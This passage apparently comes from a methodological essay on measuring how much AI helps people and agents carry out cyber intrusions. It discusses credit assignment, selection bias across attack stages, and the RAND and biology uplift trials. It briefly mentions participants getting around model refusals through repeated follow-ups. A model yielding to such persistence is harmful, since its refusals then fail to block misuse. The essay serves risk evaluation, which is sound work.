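Credit is easier to divide when there is only one handoff between the operator and the agent. In many intrusions they take turns, each reacting to what the other has just done. An agent's action might help by improving the attacker's position or by leading the operator to make a better choice later.

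*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure the second kind of influence. Its main test is a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In each round an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or substitutes another. If the patient dies, the simulation may show that a different recommendation would have saved them. That could be because the other treatment was better, or because recommending it would have prompted the clinician to step in, even if the treatment itself was no better.

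To isolate the effect that passes through the clinician, the method compares three versions of the same case.

| Version | The recommendation in question | AI's later actions | Clinician's later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | The alternative | Whatever the AI would then do | Whatever the clinician would then do |
| Actual | As it happened | As they happened | As they happened |
| Mixed | As it happened | Copied from the actual version | Copied from the changed version |

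The difference in outcome between the mixed version and the actual one is the effect carried by the clinician. Since the case happened only once, the researchers infer from the record the hidden chance factors that could have produced it, then replay the versions under those same factors. They average the difference over 100 samples of these factors.

The researchers generated 100 failed treatments for each of several levels of trust, meaning how readily the clinician accepts the AI's advice. From those treatments, they selected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The effect of the AI's actions through the clinician shrank as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. An older method still found an effect through a clinician who never overrode the AI, which makes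 no sense. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the alternatives selected for the AI had an effect of more than 75 percentage points through the clinician. Looking only at the total effect would have credited the AI with much that depended on the clinician's reaction.

A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the total effect into parts. In one example, a patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step. Of that effect, 54.4% came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. The researchers use the Shapley value to split the second part between the clinician and the AI, and they attribute more of it to the AI's later responses. They suggest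 that a clinician who couldn't have foreseen those responses should bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding, instead of all of it.

The patient's condition plays the same role as the position in an intrusion, and the clinician is much like an operator who reviews an agent's plans. In a second test, a language model planned deliveries for two simulated workers in a grid. When the researchers made one worker pick up the wrong object, the planner responded with a new instruction, but it got no credit for the later effect because only the workers could act on the grid directly. An operator who steers an agent entirely by instructions could get no credit for the same reason, which is a concern for anyone who wants to apply the method to intrusions.

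The method also needs a model of how each party behaves and how the environment responds. The sepsis simulator describes a patient with four vital signs and whether they have diabetes, and nobody has a comparable model of a company network. The inference about chance factors also assumes that each factor always pushes its variable the same way along a fixed ranking of values. In a test where Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the right answers, choosing the wrong ranking could cause large errors, although their sepsis results held up under five other rankings. For cases where such assumptions fail, they suggest calculating upper and lower bounds on the effects, but the shares may then no longer add up to the total.

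## Comparing late stages when different people and agents reach them

The success rate at a late stage also depends on who gets far enough to attempt it. If an AI model helps more beginners through the first stage, more beginners attempt the second, and many of them fail. The second-stage success rate can then fall even if the model helps everyone who attempts that stage. This is called selection. The mix of people or agents being compared changes because only successful attempts reach the later stages. Selection makes it hard to tell which stages AI helps with, even in a randomised trial.

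### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run the trial whose challenges Sperisen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. The trial included three attack chains, each covering an entire attack.

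Almost nobody completed the more difficult chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with more technical skill. RAND found that the uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. With so few participants, even a large difference is uncertain. For example, if 38% of about 40 novices with AI completed the chain, and 20% of about 40 without it did, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be nearly 20 points. The margin would be wider still for the difference between AI's effect on novices and its effect on technical participants, so the trial is weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

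Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. An "execution" boost would instead improve their performance on every task. RAND recommends that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers. This safeguard would address most of the problem if AI mainly gets people started, but if AI also helps at late stages, experienced attackers benefit too.

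These results are for chatbots from 2025, which participants could use for up to eight hours on the harder challenges. Agents have since solved all the challenges, so the human may now only have to install and run one. According to Sperisen and colleagues, some non-technical people may still find this daunting, but chatbots can help with that as well.

### A success rate that falls although everyone improves

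Comparing how people with and without AI performed once they reached a late stage can mislead an evaluator who is checking the onboarding explanation. In an invented two-stage trial, half the participants are strong and half are weak, and AI raises everyone's chance of success at both stages.

| Chance of passing | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, strong participants | 80% | 90% |
| Stage 1, weak participants | 10% | 70% |
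| Stage 2, strong participants who reach it | 60% | 65% |
| Stage 2, weak participants who reach it | 10% | 15% |

With 2,000 people in each group, the expected results are as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong participants who reach stage 2 | 800 | 900 |
| Weak participants who reach stage 2 | 100 | 700 |
| Participants who pass stage 2 | 490 | 690 |
| Stage 2 success rate among those who reach it | 54% | 43% |
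| Overall success rate | 24.5% | 34.5% |

AI adds 5 percentage points to each person's chance of success at stage 2, but the observed success rate falls by 11 points because weak participants make up 11% of the people who reach stage 2 without AI and 44% of those who reach it with AI. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but they differ by stage 2.

The totals would be the same if all the participants were equally skilled and AI *lowered* each person's chance of succeeding at stage 2 from 54% to 43%. An evaluator who sees only the totals can't tell whether AI helped or hurt at that stage.

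Selection can also make AI look helpful at a stage where it has no effect. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of strong and weak participants, and half of each group passes stage 1 without AI. AI raises the strong group's pass rate to 90% and leaves the weak group's unchanged. If strong participants still have a 60% chance of passing stage 2 and weak participants a 10% chance, the observed stage 2 pass rate rises from 35% to 42%. This could happen if skilled people are better at getting around a model's refusals. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

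Counting successes among everyone who started also doesn't show whether AI helps with execution or only with onboarding. In the invented trial, AI raises the share of starters who pass stage 1 by 35 points and the share who pass both stages by 10. If AI gave no help at stage 2, the second increase would be 6 points. Uplift is strongest at the first stage in both cases, so the pattern RAND observed could occur with or without an execution boost.

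The same difficulty affects RAND's results on speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These results were also statistically insignificant, and both figures leave out people who never finished. Suppose AI halves everyone's time, from two hours to one for strong people and from six hours to three for weak ones. If only strong people finish without AI, and equal numbers of strong and weak people finish with it, the average finisher takes two hours either way, so AI would appear to save no time.

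For agents, the mix of targets can cause the same error as the mix of people. The table can describe an old agent and a new one if soft targets replace the "strong" participants and hard targets replace the "weak" ones. The new agent looks worse at stage 2 because it gets into hard networks that the old one rarely entered. This error doesn't arise when an agent reaches every stage in every run, as two OpenAI models did by completing all their runs on Zero Energy.

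### The same problem in research on schooling

Sociologists have argued about this kind of selection for decades. In the early 1980s, Robert Mare modelled education as a series of transitions from one level to the next. He estimated the effect of family background on each transition using only the people who had passed all the earlier ones. The share of those people who make the next transition is the same kind of rate as conditional stage success.

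Mare found that family background mattered less at each later educational transition, contrary to what researchers had believed. *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions* reconfirmed the result, and Lucas (2001), in *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, says the pattern appears to be almost universal. A natural explanation is that parents have less influence as their children get older, which resembles RAND's explanation that AI matters most at the start.

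But selection could produce the pattern without any decline in influence. Suppose half the children from each background are able, and that a privileged background adds 40 percentage points to any child's chance of passing each of two transitions. Able children pass 90% of the time if they are privileged and 50% if they aren't, while less able children pass 50% and 10% of the time. At the first transition, 70% of privileged children and 30% of the others pass, a gap of 40 points. Among those who pass, 83% of the less privileged children are able, compared with 64% of the privileged ones. The pass rates at the second transition are therefore 76% for privileged children and 43% for the others, and the gap shrinks to 32 points.

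In *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, Cameron and Heckman (1998) showed that Mare's model implicitly treats students as short-sighted, and that the usual explanation of its results depends on arbitrary assumptions about statistical distributions. Their own model, in which students make deliberate choices, accounted for the same data with fewer parameters. Lucas notes that some researchers responded to such difficulties by calling for an end to research on educational transitions.

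*Not All Transitions Are Equal* (Buis, 2017) discusses another of Cameron and Heckman's objections, about the scale of the effects. Mare's model measures effects in odds, the number of successes per failure. In the example, a privileged background multiplies every child's odds by nine, from 1 to 9 for able children and from 1/9 to 1 for the rest. But among all children at the first transition, the odds rise from 3/7 to 7/3, a factor of only 5.4. Nobody has dropped out yet, so selection can't explain the smaller factor. The factor for a mixed group depends on how much its members differ in ability, and each transition changes that. An evaluator who compares AI's effect on the odds at an early stage with its effect at a late one may therefore be using two different scales. Effects measured in percentage points avoid this problem but are still subject to selection.

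### Weighting the stage effects

Buis accepts that Mare's model doesn't reveal causes but defends it as a description. He shows that the effect of a factor on the final outcome is a weighted sum of its effects on the transitions. For a yes-or-no factor such as access to AI, a stage gets more weight if more people reach it and if passing it improves their prospects more. With two stages, and with success defined as passing both, the formula is

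Total gain = (average stage 2 rate × change at stage 1) + (average stage 1 rate × change at stage 2)

Each average is the midpoint between the rates with and without AI. In the invented trial, this gives

0.488 × 0.35 + 0.625 × (−0.113) = 0.171 − 0.071 = 0.10

The total is right, but the formula assigns a 7-point loss to the stage where AI helped everyone. Applying the formula separately to strong and weak participants corrects this.

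| | Gain from stage 1 | Gain from stage 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | +17.1 points | −7.1 points | +10 points |
| Strong participants | +6.3 | +4.3 | +10.5 |
| Weak participants | +7.5 | +2.0 | +9.5 |
| Average of strong and weak | +6.9 | +3.1 | +10 |

Evaluators should therefore measure skill before a trial begins and compare people of similar skill at each stage. RAND divides participants into skill tiers, which makes this possible, but novices also differ from one another, so some selection will remain within each tier.

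Progress at an early stage can increase the weight of a later one, making help there more valuable. In Buis's Dutch data, among the sons of skilled manual workers, 34% of those who turned 12 in 1910 continued beyond primary school, compared with 97.5% of those who turned 12 in 1990. The weight of the next transition, into the higher secondary track, rose from 0.07 to 0.49. That transition's contribution to inequality grew about fivefold, even though a father's status had a weaker effect on the odds of passing it. In the invented trial, AI's 5-point improvement at stage 2 raises overall success by 2.25 points if people get no help at stage 1, and by 4 points if they do.

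### Counting everyone who started

Reporting the share of all starters who reach each stage is a simple precaution. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, so any difference in these shares beyond chance is an effect of AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a trial of laboratory skills. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The researchers also split four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group on every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

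The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who completes a late step has also completed the ones before it, so a group that gets ahead at the start of a task will tend to stay ahead. Help with only the first step of each task could have produced much the same result. The shares show that the AI group got further, but they don't separate AI's effect on onboarding from its effect on execution.

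Hong and colleagues say that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about the effect of AI on individual tasks. Participants chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks became available only after they had succeeded at another.

The trial also shows how leaving people out of an analysis can affect its conclusion. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The second comparison is less reliable because having AI may affect who keeps attending. In this trial, any distortion was probably small, because the two groups lost almost the same number of people and the ratio between their success rates barely changed.

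Researchers can also include people who didn't finish in a measure of speed, by averaging the time each person spent without succeeding, up to the end of the study. For cell culture, this average was about six days shorter in the AI group.

Evaluators can learn more about each stage by reading what the AI told people during it. An analysis of the trial's transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND found that the models often gave wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues found many such errors in molecular cloning, where the AI group lost its lead at the last step. But transcripts from a late stage come only from people who reached it, and skilled people may ask better questions.

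### Comparing people who would get there either way

Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) warn that comparing people with the same intermediate result doesn't reveal a causal effect unless that result is effectively random after accounting for treatment and recorded characteristics. Reaching stage 2 is rarely random, since it depends on skill.

Medical researchers face an extreme version of this problem when patients die. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life, which researchers can't measure in patients who have died. If the drug keeps the sickest patients alive, the survivors who took it may have a worse average quality of life than the survivors who didn't, even if it made each of those who took it feel better.

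Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002, groups people by what would happen to them both with and without the treatment. The invented trial has the following groups.

| Group | Reaches stage 2 without AI | Reaches stage 2 with AI | Share of starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reach it either way | Yes | Yes | 45% |
| Needs AI to reach it | No | Yes | 35% |
| Would reach it only without AI | Yes | No | 0% |
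| Would never reach it | No | No | 20% |

The fair comparison at stage 2 is among people who would reach it with or without AI, because AI doesn't change who is in that group. The shares in the table rest on the assumption that AI never prevents anyone from reaching stage 2. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the equivalent assumption that treatment never reduces survival. Under this assumption, everyone who reaches stage 2 without AI would also reach it with AI, and so belongs to the group. The people who reach stage 2 with AI include both that group and people who needed AI to get there, and nobody can tell the two apart.

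Evaluators can still calculate the range of possible answers. Of every 100 starters with AI, 80 reach stage 2 and 34.5 pass it. The "either way" group accounts for 45 of those 80. If all 34.5 successes came from this group, its success rate would be 77%, and if none did, it would be 0%. The group's rate without AI is 54%, so the effect of AI at stage 2 is between −54 and +22 points. The true effect is +5, but evaluators can't tell from the totals alone whether AI helped.

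Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming that people who would reach stage 2 without AI are at least as good at it as people who need AI to reach it. The first group's success rate with AI is then at least the observed average of 43%, and the range shrinks to between −11 and +22 points. The assumption is plausible, but evaluators can't test it.

Recording skill in advance helps more. Of every 100 strong participants, 80 reach stage 2 without AI and 90 with it, so only 10 need AI to get there. For the 80 who would reach it either way, the possible effect is between +0.6 and +13 points, which is enough to show that AI helps them. For weak participants, the corresponding range is −10 to +90 points, which is too wide to show whether AI helps or hurts. The bounds widen as AI changes more people's chances of reaching the stage, so they are least informative when AI has a large onboarding effect.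 These ranges also leave out sampling error, which would be considerable in a trial of 157 people.

If AI sometimes prevents people from reaching stage 2, for example by giving them bad advice, the "either way" group could be as small as 25% of starters, and the ranges would be even wider.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these groups are. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* argues that nobody knows who belongs to them, that the group of interest may be tiny or empty, and that estimating its effect requires assumptions no real experiment could disprove. In the panel discussion in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen pointed out that researchers can't identify the people who would catch HIV whether or not they received a vaccine. Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which his team had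 used for the main analysis of an HIV vaccine trial.

For a misuse assessment, the bigger problem is that the fair comparison leaves out the new attackers evaluators worry about, those who need AI to reach stage 2. In the invented trial, they account for 7.75 points of the 10-point gain in overall success, and people who would reach stage 2 anyway account for only 2.25. Principal stratification can help show whether AI improves execution, but it doesn't measure the total danger.

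### Choosing at random who continues

Evaluators can avoid guessing about hidden groups by randomising again at a checkpoint. When participants reach stage 2, the evaluators randomly assign each one to continue with or without AI. The invented trial would then have four stage 2 rates instead of two.

| Who reached stage 2 | Continues without AI | Continues with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
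| People without AI at stage 1 | 54.4% | 59.4% | +5 points |
| People with AI at stage 1 | 38.1% | 43.1% | +5 points |

Both rows show the true effect because the people within each row have the same mix of skill. The original trial produced only the 54.4% and the 43.1%, which come from different rows.

AI's measured effect at stage 2 can differ between the two rows. If AI added 10 points at stage 2 for weak participants and nothing for strong ones, the effect would be about 1 point in the top row and 4 in the bottom row, because more weak participants reach stage 2 when they have AI at stage 1. Evaluators should therefore report how participants reached the checkpoint along with the effect.

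Switching people's tools partway through can also distort the result. Someone who relied on AI at stage 1 may not understand the position the AI reached, and may do worse without it than someone who never had it. Participants who know they might lose the AI may also work differently while they have it. Evaluators can reduce these problems by having new people continue from saved positions with the same notes, and randomly assigning AI to half of them. But these newcomers may do better or worse than the original participants would have.

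The number of people needed is a more serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the bottom row, evaluators would need about 1,500 people in each half, all of whom had already reached stage 2. Detecting a 20-point difference would take fewer than 100 in each half, but even that is more people than RAND's whole trial had. Very few of that trial's participants got through the harder chains.

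Testers can start everyone at stage 2 instead of waiting for people to reach it. In the invented trial, 35% of all participants would pass from there without AI and 40% with it, which is again the 5-point effect. But half of the participants would be weak, and few of those would reach stage 2 by themselves. The result is most relevant to attackers who can get their starting position from someone else.

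The same design can compare a human with an agent. The evaluators save the positions that the human or the agent reaches, then randomly choose which of the two continues from each one. The agent can also continue from a copy of every position given to a human, so the two can be compared on the same positions. This requires many more agent runs but no more people.
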